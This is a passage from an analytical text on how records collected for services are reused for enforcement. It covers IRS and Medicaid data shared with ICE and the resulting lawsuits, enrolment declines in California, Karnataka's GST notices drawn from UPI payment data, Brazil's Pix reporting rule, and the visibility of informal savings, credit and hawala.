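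A community can't withdraw images that thousands of people have copied, but consent can still apply to what people do next, such as offering a prize for finding places or publishing their coordinates. OpenAI could have shown the judges exact locations but kept those locations off the livestream until people living nearby had agreed. A journal or heritage agency could adopt the same rule. These institutions have reputations to protect and often need permits, so a community's refusal has some influence on them, though it has very little on a land-grabber who has the same images and doesn't intend to publish anything.

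## Do records stay with the agency that collected them? Undocumented workers and residents in the United States

A cleaner without legal status can't negotiate with the US tax authority over what it records about her. The law requires her to file a tax return, which includes her address. If she enrols in a public health programme, that programme has her address too. How much she risks by giving her address depends on whether immigration officers trying to deport her can get it.

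Each of the main views about visibility depends on whether records stay with the agency that collected them. Advocates of inclusion want people like her to come forward. Under contextual integrity, a tax office could know things that the immigration police don't. Community control does little to protect a group if the institution it has chosen to trust passes on the group's records. Since 2025 the US government has used tax and health records to look for people to deport. This is an example of purpose drift, the use of data for something other than the purpose for which people gave it, and the resulting lawsuits have made an unusual amount of detail public.

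### A map on the officer's phone

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, uses a tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), developed by the data analytics company Palantir. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarises what the news outlet 404 Media learned about the tool from internal ICE documents. ELITE can fill a map with possible deportation targets, compile a dossier on each person and attach a "confidence score" to the person's current address. Its data come from government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet. One source is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026).

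Health and tax records are valuable for finding people who have moved. Suppose an old immigration file places a man in one town, but last spring he gave a clinic an address in another. An officer with both records could try the newer address first instead of going to a home where the man no longer lives. How ELITE weighs such records and how often it is wrong are not public.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes the tool more modestly, saying that ELITE produces "normalized address data". These are addresses put into a standard form, so that a computer treats "12 Oak St., #3" and "12 Oak Street, Apt 3" as the same home. DHS also says ELITE is not supposed to be a "principal basis" for decisions with legal effect, and has therefore not classed it as "high impact". A White House memorandum requires agencies to manage the risks of high-impact AI, but Engelberg-Nolan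 and colleagues think DHS probably has no such duty for ELITE as long as its classification stands.

According to Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues, officers' sworn testimony and later press reports indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many people with an "immigration nexus" live close together. Both accounts of the software could be accurate, since plotting clean addresses on a map shows where they cluster. DHS could also argue that the map is not the main basis for an arrest, because an officer still has to establish the person's status first.

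That argument doesn't cover the choice of which neighbourhood to go to. If the testimony is right, ELITE helps officers make that choice, which also affects the citizens and legal residents who live there. This group-level inference can be useful to ICE even if many individual addresses are out of date. The "high impact" label seems to fit this use better than DHS's classification allows.

ICE also gave many people access to ELITE quickly. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the app appeared on deportation officers' phones during an enforcement surge in Minneapolis last winter, as the agency was adding more than 12,000 employees. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said that new recruits could open it before passing a full background check. The government has never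 published the legally required privacy assessment for the app.

Another law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, might give targets a chance to correct mistakes. Before agencies act against people based on a "matching program" that the act covers, they must notify them and let them verify the information. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no clear indication that anyone had received such a notice because of ELITE, but they say too little is public to tell whether the act covers ELITE. A notice would tell a person that ICE was looking for her, so ICE has an obvious reason to prefer that the act not apply.

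### The government's case for sharing

The administration has publicly defended information sharing across agencies as "essential to identify who is in our country". Its statement, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*, also mentioned violent criminals.

There is a serious argument for sharing these records with ICE. Some of the people ICE is looking for have already received a final order to leave, which has no effect if they stay and ICE can't find them. Another government department may have their current address, and it seems odd to pay for a search when that department could quickly provide it. Better addresses should also mean fewer visits to the wrong homes. Voters who want immigration law enforced can reasonably ask why ICE shouldn't be able to use the address on a tax form.

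The argument is strongest for people with final removal orders or convictions for violence, and weaker for a programme that reaches many others. *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* (Ong, Luebeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the people immigration officers arrested in California between June and December 2025 had no criminal convictions. Some of them may still have had removal orders. But a health programme's address list doesn't separate people who have had a hearing from those who haven't, and much of the legal fight has been about how far the government may go beyond the first group.

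For tax records, Congress had also set out in detail when one department may learn what another knows.

### How the tax agency came to send 47,289 addresses

Congress made tax returns confidential by default in 1976, after the Watergate scandal and White House attempts to harass people on an "enemies list". Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the exception at the centre of the dispute. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, may give another agency certain information for a criminal investigation that has nothing to do with tax. The agency must ask in writing and supply:

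- the taxpayer's name and address
- the tax years it is asking about
- the law under which it is investigating
- the reason the information is or may be relevant.

Only officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding may receive the information, and they may use it solely for that work.

For years the IRS took this to mean that nobody could request only an address. A 2012 reference guide stated this rule, and the agency's manual still read "Requests for addresses only are invalid" in 2025. In 2017 the IRS told The Washington Post that it was not authorised to share tax data with ICE. People who can't get a Social Security number, the usual identifier on an American tax return, can file with a taxpayer identification number from the IRS instead. Edwards describes members of Somos Un Pueblo Unido, one of the groups that sued, who work and file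 this way. Some have outstanding deportation orders.

On 7 April 2025, DHS and the IRS signed an agreement. Under it, ICE would send the IRS the names of people with final removal orders who were under criminal investigation for failing to leave, along with the other details the law requires. The IRS would check each request, reject any that did not meet the requirements, and give ICE the last address it had for each remaining person.

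In practice, the IRS was less strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE sent a file on about 1.28 million people and received addresses for 47,289 of them, or 3.7 per cent. For 42,695 of those people, an IRS program matched the name and identification number in ICE's file to a tax record and returned the address on that record. The program never compared that address with the one ICE had supplied, and only required ICE's address field to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postcode.

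Some of ICE's entries therefore got through with no street name, or with the words "Unknown Address". An agency must already have an address for the person it asks about, so it may use tax records to learn more about someone it has some trace of, but not to find someone it has lost altogether. By answering requests with no usable address, the IRS searched for people on ICE's behalf.

In February 2026 the IRS admitted that it had sent addresses in response to incomplete requests, by its estimate for less than 5 per cent of the 47,289 people, or fewer than 2,400. District Judge Kollar-Kotelly counted about 42,695 violations. Her count was higher because the IRS included only people for whom ICE's address turned out to be deficient, while she included everyone whose request the IRS had granted by number without confirming that it contained an address, even if it did contain a good one.

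In *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the tax agency, also found that the criteria in the automated process could not match records "accurately and consistently" (extract in TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE*, 2026). A false match could send immigration officers to the home of a taxpayer they had never asked about.

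### Two appeals rulings on the same agreement

Two panels of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled on different questions about the arrangement in 2026. In February one panel refused to halt the sharing, and in September another upheld an order blocking it. Both rulings are preliminary, meaning the judges decided only who would probably win.

| | *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos* | *Center for Taxpayer Rights* |
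|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 24 February 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| What the plaintiffs challenged | The written agreement | The procedure the IRS used |
| Main question | May the IRS ever give ICE an address alone? | Did the IRS meet the conditions for doing so? |
| Court's answer | Probably yes | Probably not |
| Effect | No order against sharing | The existing block stays |

In the February case, the panel concluded that the IRS may release an address by itself if the request is valid. Under the exception for criminal investigations, the IRS can't release "taxpayer return information", meaning information that the taxpayer or her representative supplied. But for this exception, Congress excluded a taxpayer's identity from that category, even if the taxpayer supplied it, and it had already defined identity to include a mailing address. The agency's older, stricter reading in manuals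 and guides couldn't change what the statute allowed. The panel didn't decide whether anything the agencies did after signing was legal.

Taxpayers who relied on the old assurances were therefore trusting a policy that the IRS could drop. For anyone deciding whether to trust an agency, this is perhaps the most important part of the February ruling. The policy had lasted under several presidents, but it ended within months of a request from another department.

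The September case was about the procedure, which a lower court had blocked in November 2025. The appeals panel found two likely violations. ICE didn't have to supply a real address, and the IRS didn't limit the results to people personally and directly engaged in each investigation. A single ICE employee had received all roughly 47,000 results. If that employee had spent one hour on each person, the work would have taken about 24 years. The government replied that an officer can be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data".

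FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges found the data-sharing arrangement "indisputably contravenes" the tax code. They called the complaint that the block would hinder law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court". They also warned that officials who wilfully and unlawfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties.

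Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that Judge Patricia Millett pressed the government at oral argument on whether the faulty disclosures were separate from its policy. She asked why an IRS official's sworn account of them didn't represent the policy, since it "essentially described" the exchange programme. The panel later treated the procedure as a policy that a court could review, because it departed so far from the written agreement.

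Together, the rulings let ICE get addresses from the IRS only when an officer is working on a criminal case against a particular person, already has an address for them and explains why the tax record may matter. Software could fill in the form for a million people, but ICE would still need officers personally working on all those cases. The September ruling therefore restores some of the effort that finding people used to take, at least until Congress changes the law.

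It came too late to stop the first 47,289 addresses from being shared. In a separate case over those addresses, a Massachusetts judge ordered ICE and DHS in February 2026 not to view, copy, use or distribute the tax information they had received. The government appealed, and the First Circuit heard the case on 7 October. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the judges repeatedly suggested that the administration's reading of the exception could let it go after nearly anyone's tax returns.

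### The Medicaid file that kept coming back

The Medicaid dispute is harder for privacy advocates because a judge allowed some of the sharing. Fortune reported that in 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, agreed to let ICE receive personal data on nearly 80 million patients. More than 20 states with Democratic attorneys general sued. In December 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, ruled that CMS could give ICE some details about immigrants without lawful status in those states, including their home addresses, dates of birth and immigration status.

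The ruling let ICE look for those patients using the addresses they had given to get medical coverage, an open case of purpose drift. Chhabria's order still protected other patients as long as CMS could separate the two groups.

It could not do so reliably. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reconstructs what happened from court filings. On 7 January 2026, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. At a hearing in April, Chhabria warned that if the government couldn't be careful enough with the data, it couldn't use it. In late May, after officials admitted sharing too much, he temporarily stopped CMS from giving ICE data for immigration enforcement.

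ICE was supposed to delete the records it shouldn't have received. Then CMS accidentally resent the January dataset while trying to send records from states that had not sued. ICE staff deleted the new copy, and an ICE official, Alberto Briseno, told the court that nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the copy from January. Briseno said he knew of no others, but the searches showed how hard it was to promise that ICE had found every version.

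ICE had also passed the January dataset to Palantir, the company behind ELITE. When the states asked how the government had made sure that contractors deleted the data, federal officials replied that ICE had sent it through a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. Deleting a file from a chat doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. The states obtained a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir did not immediately answer when Joffe-Block asked whether it had deleted the file.

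These filings describe carelessness more than a plan to evade the judge, and they don't establish that ELITE directed an officer to anyone's home because of the January file. But carelessness left the people in the file with little more protection than a deliberate plan would have. Their addresses had gone from the health agency to an enforcement agency and then to its contractor, and nobody involved could be sure where all the copies were. The states told the court that each new violation made it harder for them to assure patients that their health data were private.

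A database can't always show who is "without lawful status." The Justice Department has asked Judge Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a wider range of noncitizens, potentially everyone without permanent status. Chhabria was unsure how his order should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which temporarily shields some immigrants who came to the country as children. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told the government and 22 states to agree on the order's scope. Until someone defines the category, officials who export the data have to guess who belongs in it.

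### Getting the records from someone else

A strict rule for one agency doesn't bind others who hold the same information. TaxProf Blog cites Politico reporting that DHS and ICE have tried to obtain individual taxpayer identification numbers from private providers through procurement contracts. Critics say this circumvents the court orders against the IRS. The IRS can issue these numbers to people without legal status, so a list of holders narrows the search for undocumented people considerably, although many others on the list may be in the country lawfully. A company that has someone's number may well have a recent address too.

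A public body that wants to keep its records from ICE can also lose in court. Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge ordered Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration to comply with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter. The city could not refuse on its own authority, whatever the shelter's staff had told residents about their privacy.

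The tax case is the best evidence that a firewall, a legal or technical bar between a service's data and an enforcement agency, can work. The conditions Congress wrote in 1976 gave judges something definite to enforce fifty years later, which internal assurances did not. The case also shows the risk of relying on courts alone, because the IRS had sent the addresses months before the first order blocked the sharing. The September panel wrote that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", and the Medicaid filings show what attempting a remedy involves. This supports Alston and Carugati's argument that a mistaken record is harder to undo than a mistaken delay.

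FedScoop reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found ICE had not met the standards for safeguarding tax information before it signed the April 2025 agreement to receive it from the IRS. The acting head of the IRS left the agency over the signing.

The lawsuits are strong evidence that agencies shared data for purposes other than the original one, but much weaker evidence of how much enforcement this made possible. None of this evidence shows how many people ICE arrested because of a tax or Medicaid record. An address in a file may lead to an arrest, a visit to an empty apartment or nothing. ELITE also draws on so many sources that even an officer might struggle to tell which one supplied a useful address.

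### Who stopped enrolling

People may react to the risk even if ICE never uses their records. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up a service or a lawful act because they fear what the record of it may lead to. The most complete recent figures come from California, whose Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, had opened full coverage to adults without legal status. The state counts these adults in an "expansion" group, along with a smaller number of lawfully present adults who can't get federally funded Medicaid.

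Ong and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that this group grew to nearly 1.45 million people by the middle of 2025 and then shrank. By December it had nearly 71,000 fewer members than in June. Its enrolment fell by 4.8 per cent in the second half of the year, compared with 2.3 per cent among other adults in Medi-Cal. Immigration arrests in California more than tripled from June onwards.

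They then split the fall, which they rounded to 70,000, into three parts. The first is the number of people who would have left if the expansion group had declined at the same rate as everyone else. The second is the number who could have left because ICE had arrested them, which they estimated by counting arrested adults who might have qualified for Medi-Cal. The remainder may reflect fear.

| Part of the fall, July to December 2025 | People | Share |
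|---|---|---|
| Decline in line with other Medi-Cal adults | 33,400 | 48% |
| Direct effect of arrests, at most | 13,700 | 20% |
| Remainder, consistent with a chilling effect | 22,900 | 33% |

The arrest figure is probably too high, since some of the arrested people had never enrolled, and a lower figure would make the remainder larger. But the remainder depends much more on the first row. If the expansion group would have shrunk by 3.9 per cent anyway, instead of 2.3 per cent, the remainder would be zero. A decline that large is possible, but it would have been a sharp change for a group that had grown by 1.9 per cent in the first half of the year, while enrolment among other adults fell.

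Ong and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to have established a cause. The fall in enrolment could have other explanations. In May 2025 California's governor proposed to freeze coverage for undocumented adults from 2026, which may have discouraged some people from enrolling or renewing. Rising wages could have pushed others over the income limit. Enrolment may also dip seasonally, and the two groups may renew their cover at different times of year. The governor's proposal is the strongest of these alternatives to the chilling-effect explanation because it was aimed at undocumented adults and came just before their enrolment began to fall.

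The breakdown by ethnicity doesn't show whether fear of arrest caused the decline. The state publishes it only for enrollees aged 26 to 49. In that age range, enrollment fell 5.5 per cent among Latino members of the expansion group and 6.0 per cent among other members. If Latino residents were the most afraid of arrest, one might expect a larger decline among them. The similar numbers could mean that the fear was widespread, or that something else affected everyone in the group.

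In a national survey cited by Ong and colleagues, 13 per cent of immigrants who were probably undocumented had avoided routine activities, including seeking medical care, because of immigration enforcement. This avoidance can also affect people who have nothing to fear from ICE themselves. About 70 per cent of undocumented immigrants live with relatives who are citizens or lawfully present, and a mother who avoids the benefits office may leave her citizen child without cover too.

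The California figures can't separate fear of data sharing from fear of arrest, because arrests rose in June 2025, just before the press first reported the Medicaid agreement in July. If people left mainly because they thought ICE would get their addresses from Medi-Cal, a firewall they trusted might bring them back, but it would do much less if they were afraid of meeting officers on the way to a clinic. A study could compare places with similar levels of enforcement but different rules on sharing, although it would also have to find out whether residents knew the rules.

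Tax filing and complaints about employers also depend on trust. A cleaner who thinks the IRS will pass on her address has a reason to stop filing, and the unpaid dishwasher has a similar reason not to complain. The Medi-Cal figures can't be used to estimate how many people stop filing or decide not to complain. A patient who leaves Medi-Cal loses health cover, while a worker who stops filing breaks the law and may owe penalties, so the two groups could respond differently to the same news.

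Leaving a programme is also an unreliable way to hide. Someone who dropped out of Medi-Cal in autumn 2025 stopped giving it new information, but it still had the address she gave when she enrolled. Unless she has moved since, an officer can still use that address to find her.

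## Does financial visibility draw informal traders and savers in or drive them out?

A street vendor can leave a phone payment system more easily than a patient can leave a health programme, because she can take down her payment code and ask for cash. But her old payments stay on file, as the patient's old address does. In July 2025, thousands of small traders in the Indian state of Karnataka learned that the tax office had been adding up their phone payments.

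### How Karnataka found its unregistered traders

Customers at Indian tea stalls and vegetable carts often pay by scanning a code with their phones. The money moves through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant transfer system launched in 2016. The Takshashila Institution's *No UPI, Only Cash* describes how the government promoted UPI as a way to increase financial inclusion, and how small vendors came to trust it.

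Karnataka's Commercial Taxes Department collected traders' UPI receipts for 2021-22 to 2024-25 from the companies that provide the service. It explained its method in a press release reprinted by TaxGuru, a tax news site. Under India's goods and services tax (GST), sellers of goods must register once their annual turnover passes 4 million rupees (about $46,000), and sellers of services once it passes 2 million (about $23,000). The department looked for unregistered traders whose UPI receipts alone exceeded the threshold, which it could do without AI by adding up each trader's receipts and comparing the total with it.

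Turnover is a poor guide to what a trader earns. In *Karnataka vendors demand relief after GST notice over UPI transactions* (Pradhan), a street vendors' representative puts margins at 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, a trader with sales of 40 lakh rupees a year keeps 2 to 4 lakh, or about 550 to 1,100 rupees a day. Some traders above the GST threshold would therefore earn less than 2.5 lakh, the income at which vendors must file an income tax return.

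UPI data also doesn't show what a customer bought. Fresh vegetables, milk and bread are exempt from GST, but exempt sales still count towards the threshold for a trader who also sells taxable goods. A bakery with 30 lakh of bread sales and 15 lakh of snack sales has to register, though it owes tax only on the snacks. A trader who sells only exempt goods doesn't have to register. The department couldn't tell these two kinds of trader apart, so it wrote to both and asked them to prove what they sold.

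The best-known notice went to Shankargouda Hadimani, who has sold vegetables near a school in Haveri since 2021. The News Minute's *Karnataka* reports that officials counted 1.63 crore rupees (16.3 million) of UPI receipts over four years and demanded 29 lakh in tax. Eighteen per cent of 1.63 crore is 29.3 lakh, so officials seem to have taxed all his receipts at that rate, although he owed no tax if he sold only vegetables.

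His receipts averaged 40.75 lakh a year, barely over the limit. If 2 per cent of that money had come from something other than sales, his average would have fallen below it. Many traders said their totals included such money. According to Deccan Herald's *Siddaramaiah waives old GST dues of small traders*, trade representatives complained to the state's chief minister, Siddaramaiah, that officials had counted loans and transfers between relatives. Vendors who share payment codes, as Rattan found some doing in Delhi, would have the same problem, because one account can hold several people's takings.

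The department replied that UPI totals were more likely to understate sales, since traders also take cash. That is probably right for many traders. But each trader's notice was based on her own total, and other traders' unrecorded cash doesn't correct a total that includes a family loan.

It is also somewhat unclear whether officials counted one year's receipts or several years' combined. A bakers' leader told The News Minute that people taking 2,000 or 3,000 rupees a day had received notices. At 3,000 a day, receipts come to about 11 lakh a year, or nearly 44 lakh over four years. A tax official, Meera Suresh Pandit, said the test was receipts "in a year", but Deccan Herald reported that Siddaramaiah spoke of more than 40 lakh over two to three years. If local offices sometimes added the years together, they sent notices to traders who had never been liable.

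### How many notices

Reported numbers range from about 6,000 to 14,000, probably mostly because the counts were made at different stages. Free Press Journal's *Bengaluru Street Vendors Shun UPI After GST Notices* reports more than 5,500 notices "in the first stage", close to the nearly 6,000 in The Week's *GST notices based on UPI transaction*. Deccan Herald reports nearly 18,000 notices to around 9,000 traders, or about two each, perhaps because officials sent separate notices for different tax years.

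The figure of 14,000 traders appeared in an early Times of India report, published on 14 July and reposted in Taxo's *Using UPI data, government cracks down on un-registered traders* (2025). It may be the number of traders the analysis had flagged rather than the number who had been contacted. The department supports a lower count in a second press note, also on TaxGuru, which puts recent notices at less than 10 per cent of the 98,915 traders in its simplified tax scheme, or fewer than 9,900. The best estimate is about 9,000 traders, though another Deccan Herald report gives 7,000.

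### "No UPI, only cash"

By 19 July small traders in several cities had stopped taking phone payments. Vendors at KR Market, a large wholesale market in Bengaluru, put up handwritten signs refusing UPI. Pradhan reports that stall owners feared harassment by tax officials and even eviction by the city, which had nothing to do with GST. They assumed that government offices would share information with each other.

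Pandit insisted that the notices were not final demands. Traders could reply with documents, and officials would send three reminders and visit if necessary before assessing anyone. But the early notices set out a possible tax bill at 18 per cent with interest and a penalty, which a vendor could easily take for a demand. According to Taxo's *State and Centre have to agree on reprieve for small traders* (2025), the department changed the notices' format after the outcry.

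The bills were large partly because the flat 1 per cent rate, which registered traders with turnover below 1.5 crore can choose, does not cover sales made before registration. Suppose a shop sells 50 lakh of taxable snacks a year. At the flat rate it owes 50,000 rupees. If officials find it later and apply 18 per cent to everything, as the first notices did, it owes 9 lakh for the same year, about twice its profit even on a 10 per cent margin. A trader registered under the ordinary rules would have added the tax to her prices and deducted the tax on her supplies, but a shop billed later cannot collect the tax from last year's customers.

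Trade associations called for a boycott of UPI and a strike on 25 July. On 23 July, tea and coffee vendors stopped selling drinks with milk, and members of a workers' organisation, the Karnataka Karmika Parishat, wore black bands. Party rivalry sharpened the dispute, since Congress governed Karnataka and the BJP governed the country. A BJP minister accused the state government of taking money from the poor to pay for its welfare schemes.

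Siddaramaiah met the traders' associations the same day and agreed that the state would not collect old arrears from small traders who registered and paid tax from then on. It would also collect nothing from people who sold only exempt goods. The Week's *GST notice row Won't pursue cases 2-3 years old* reports that the associations withdrew their strike call. The Parishat, which said it had not been invited to the meeting, kept to its plan.

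This forbearance was unusually open, and it came with a condition. The state first used the records as evidence of what traders owed, then as a reason to start afresh. Bakers' leader Abhilash Shetty said afterwards that the associations would hold drives to get their members to register, which they had shown no sign of doing while the old bills stood.

### What happened to payments and registrations

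Karnataka's share of India's UPI transactions fell by 22 per cent between April and July 2025, from 7.06 per cent to 5.48 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *UPI Transactions by State*. This may not mean that people there were leaving UPI, because Maharashtra's share fell by 26 per cent and Uttar Pradesh's by 21 per cent over the same months, and neither state had Karnataka's dispute. Srinivasan and Mahadevan (2025) note that the state breakdown was newly published, so a change in how many payments carried a state label could have lowered all three shares.

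National use of UPI kept growing. The Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators* (2025) lists about 688 million UPI payment codes in July 2025 and 698 million in August. Outlook Money (2026) reports that UPI was handling 24.51 billion transactions a month by August 2026, up 22 per cent in a year.

The national totals are too large to show whether the notices drove traders away. If all 9,000 traders had each given up 100 phone payments a day, the loss would have been 27 million a month, or little more than a tenth of 1 per cent of the national figure. The signs in KR Market are better evidence that some people left, but nobody counted the signs or recorded when they came down. The trade activist Sajjanraj Mehta saw vendors in markets and grocery shops turning to cash, while phone payments held up where customers were used to them. SahilOnline's *Karnataka CM Shivakumar urges nationwide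 opposition to UPI MDR charges* (2026) reports a new fee of 0.4 per cent on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees from October 2026. The fee gives traders another reason to prefer cash, so later data will be even harder to interpret.

Active GST registrations also rose nationally, from 15.2 million in July 2025 (The Week, *GST enforcement should be balanced with sensitivity*, 2025) to 16.7 million by the end of June 2026 (Mani, *Nearly 8 lakh GST registrations in 6 months, UP leads the way*, 2026). Mani credits much of the recent growth to a quicker process, introduced in November 2025, that registers low-risk applicants within three working days. Karnataka is not among the three states Mani lists as adding the most registrations. Karnataka officials had expected at least 100,000 more traders to register, but these figures don't show whether that happened. If it did, the quicker process may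 have contributed more than the notices.

Officials spoke of an extra 10,000 crore rupees from unregistered businesses, but the state was unlikely ever to collect that much. A hundred thousand traders paying 1 per cent on sales of 40 lakh each would bring in 400 crore. Even if all of them had sales at the scheme's ceiling of 1.5 crore, they would pay only 1,500 crore. Reaching 10,000 crore depended on back taxes or on much bigger firms, and the state had just given up most of the back taxes.

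India's finance minister told parliament that central tax authorities had issued no notices based on UPI payments, according to *K'taka witnesses 5x jump in GST evasion at Rs 39,577 cr* (Deccan Herald, 2025). *Centre plans GST nudge for small traders* (Prasad, 2025) reported that the central authorities planned a gentler approach. Karnataka, however, kept automating. The *Minutes of the State Co-ordination Committee Meeting held on 26.09.2025* (Principal Chief Commissioner of Central Tax, Bengaluru Zone, 2025) record the state's tax commissioner as saying that his department was building software to choose taxpayers for enforcement "with minimum human intervention".

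The same minutes describe a different approach in a drive against fake tax credits. Software flagged suspicious firms, officers visited their premises within 48 hours, and about 90 per cent of the flagged firms turned out to be fake. An officer who visited Hadimani's stall would have seen that it sold vegetables.

### Brazil's rule that nobody had to fear

Karnataka's traders were reacting to real notices, whereas six months earlier people in Brazil had reacted to a rule that had not yet cost anyone anything and that reduced reporting for many of them.

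Before 2025, Brazilian banks had to tell the tax authority when an individual's monthly transactions passed 2,000 reais. A new rule raised that threshold to 5,000 reais (about $800) from January 2025, but it also extended the duty to fintech firms, the app-based companies where many poorer Brazilians keep their money. Someone moving 3,000 reais a month through a bank would no longer be reported, while someone moving 6,000 through an app would be reported for the first time. The reports gave monthly totals, not individual purchases, and the rule created no tax.

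Rumours spread online that the government was about to tax Pix. Transfers in the week of 4 to 10 January were 10.9 per cent below those on the same days of December. The central bank denied that the rumours were the cause, and it had a reasonable case, because transfers normally fall after December, when Brazilians shop for Christmas and employees receive an extra month's salary. Only a comparison with the same weeks in earlier years could show how much of the fall was due to fear of the tax.

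The government revoked the rule on 15 January, which restored the old, lower threshold for banks. This slightly increased surveillance of bank customers, including those who had protested against it, but not of customers who used fintechs.

Even if some people left Pix, total use soon grew. The central bank's single-day record rose from 252.1 million transactions on 20 December 2024, before the dispute, to 276.7 million on 6 June 2025. Record days tend to fall near payday and provide little evidence about whether individual street vendors went back to cash, but they do rule out a lasting general retreat from Pix.

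The reporting duty returned in late August 2025. A day after a large police operation against organised crime's use of fintechs, the tax authority gave fintechs the same reporting duties as banks. On 5 September Pix set another record, of 290 million transactions. The state could now see much the same information as under the January rule, but this time it had presented the change as a measure against criminal gangs, and users didn't visibly flee. That makes it hard to believe that reporting alone drives people out. People's beliefs about its purpose seem to matter at least as much.

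### Lending circles that leave a record

Savers have their own ways of staying out of view. In a rotating savings group, like the Dar es Salaam cook's lending circle, members pay a fixed sum at each meeting and one of them takes the pot. If ten neighbours each put in 20,000 shillings a week, one member gets 200,000 each week, and everybody has had a turn after ten weeks.

Saving alone, each member would need ten weeks to collect that amount. In the circle they wait 5.5 weeks on average, and nobody waits more than ten. The first to collect in effect borrows 180,000 shillings without interest, and the last lends to everyone else. Someone who takes an early turn may then stop paying. Circles deal with this by admitting people whom members know and by giving newcomers a late turn. This works because the members are visible to one another, though not to outsiders.

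This also means that banks don't take years of punctual payments into account. Mission Asset Fund, a charity in San Francisco, tries to change that by documenting each circle as a set of interest-free loans and reporting members' payments to credit bureaus, the companies that compile borrowing histories. Members know this when they sign. A 2013 evaluation by San Francisco State University researchers found that credit scores rose by an average of 168 points. The figure is hard to interpret if it includes people who started with no score, and people who volunteer to have their payments reported are probably confident that they can make them.

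The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Targeting Credit Builder Loans* (2020) gives firmer evidence from a similar product, small loans whose main purpose is to create a payment record. Among people with no existing debt, the loan raised the likelihood of having a credit score by 24 per cent. Among those already in debt, scores fell slightly, apparently because some struggled with one more monthly payment. Reporting therefore helps a member without debt but can hurt one who already has it. In an unrecorded circle, a woman who pays a week late because her child is ill can explain this to her neighbours, but a credit bureau receives only the late payment.

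Visibility doesn't guarantee a loan either. Householders in Buenos Aires who gained the kind of legal title de Soto advocated rarely got one. Citizen Matters' *Making women vendors financially secure* found that UPI payments did not reliably help women who ran stalls in India get credit.

### Loans from a phone's history

Some lenders use phone data instead of credit bureau records to score borrowers. A borrower installs an app or applies through her mobile money account, and a model compares her records with those of past customers who did or didn't repay. It might use how often she tops up her phone, how regular her calls are or how much money passes through her account. If her score is high enough, the loan arrives in minutes. The first loans are small, and the limit rises as she repays.

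Mobile phone data predict whether borrowers repay. Björkegren and Grissen (2020), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied customers of a South American telephone company. The fifth of borrowers their model ranked riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it ranked safest. The model did about as well for people with no financial history, whom a bank could not have scored.

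Access to loans can help households cope with setbacks. M-Shwari, a Kenyan service, lends only to people above a cut-off score. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) compares people just above that score with people just below it. About a third of those eligible borrowed. Eligible households were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed, such as medicine or school fees, after a setback. The loans added to other borrowing and did not replace it.

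Digital loans also leave many people behind on their payments. In surveys by CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, about half of digital borrowers in Kenya and Tanzania had repaid late. In Tanzania 31 per cent had defaulted, compared with 12 per cent in Kenya. A lender whose model ranks borrowers well can still accept many defaults, as long as fees from the other borrowers cover them.

The worst abuses came from data that had nothing to do with ability to pay. Some lending apps copied borrowers' contact lists, then called their relatives, employers and friends to shame them into repaying. A vendor who shared her phone data to get a loan for stock could expose everyone in her contacts to debt collectors, though none of them had agreed to it. India's central bank barred lending apps from accessing phone contacts and call logs in 2022, and Kenya's data protection commissioner fined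 lenders over the practice in 2023.

### Hawala and the bank's alarms

Hawala is a way to send money through brokers who trust each other. A cleaner in London hands £200 and a small fee to a broker, who messages a partner in Hargeisa, in Somaliland. The partner gives the cleaner's mother the equivalent in cash, often the same day. No money has crossed a border, so the London broker now owes the partner £200. They cancel this debt against transfers in the other direction or settle it later through a bank or a shipment of goods.

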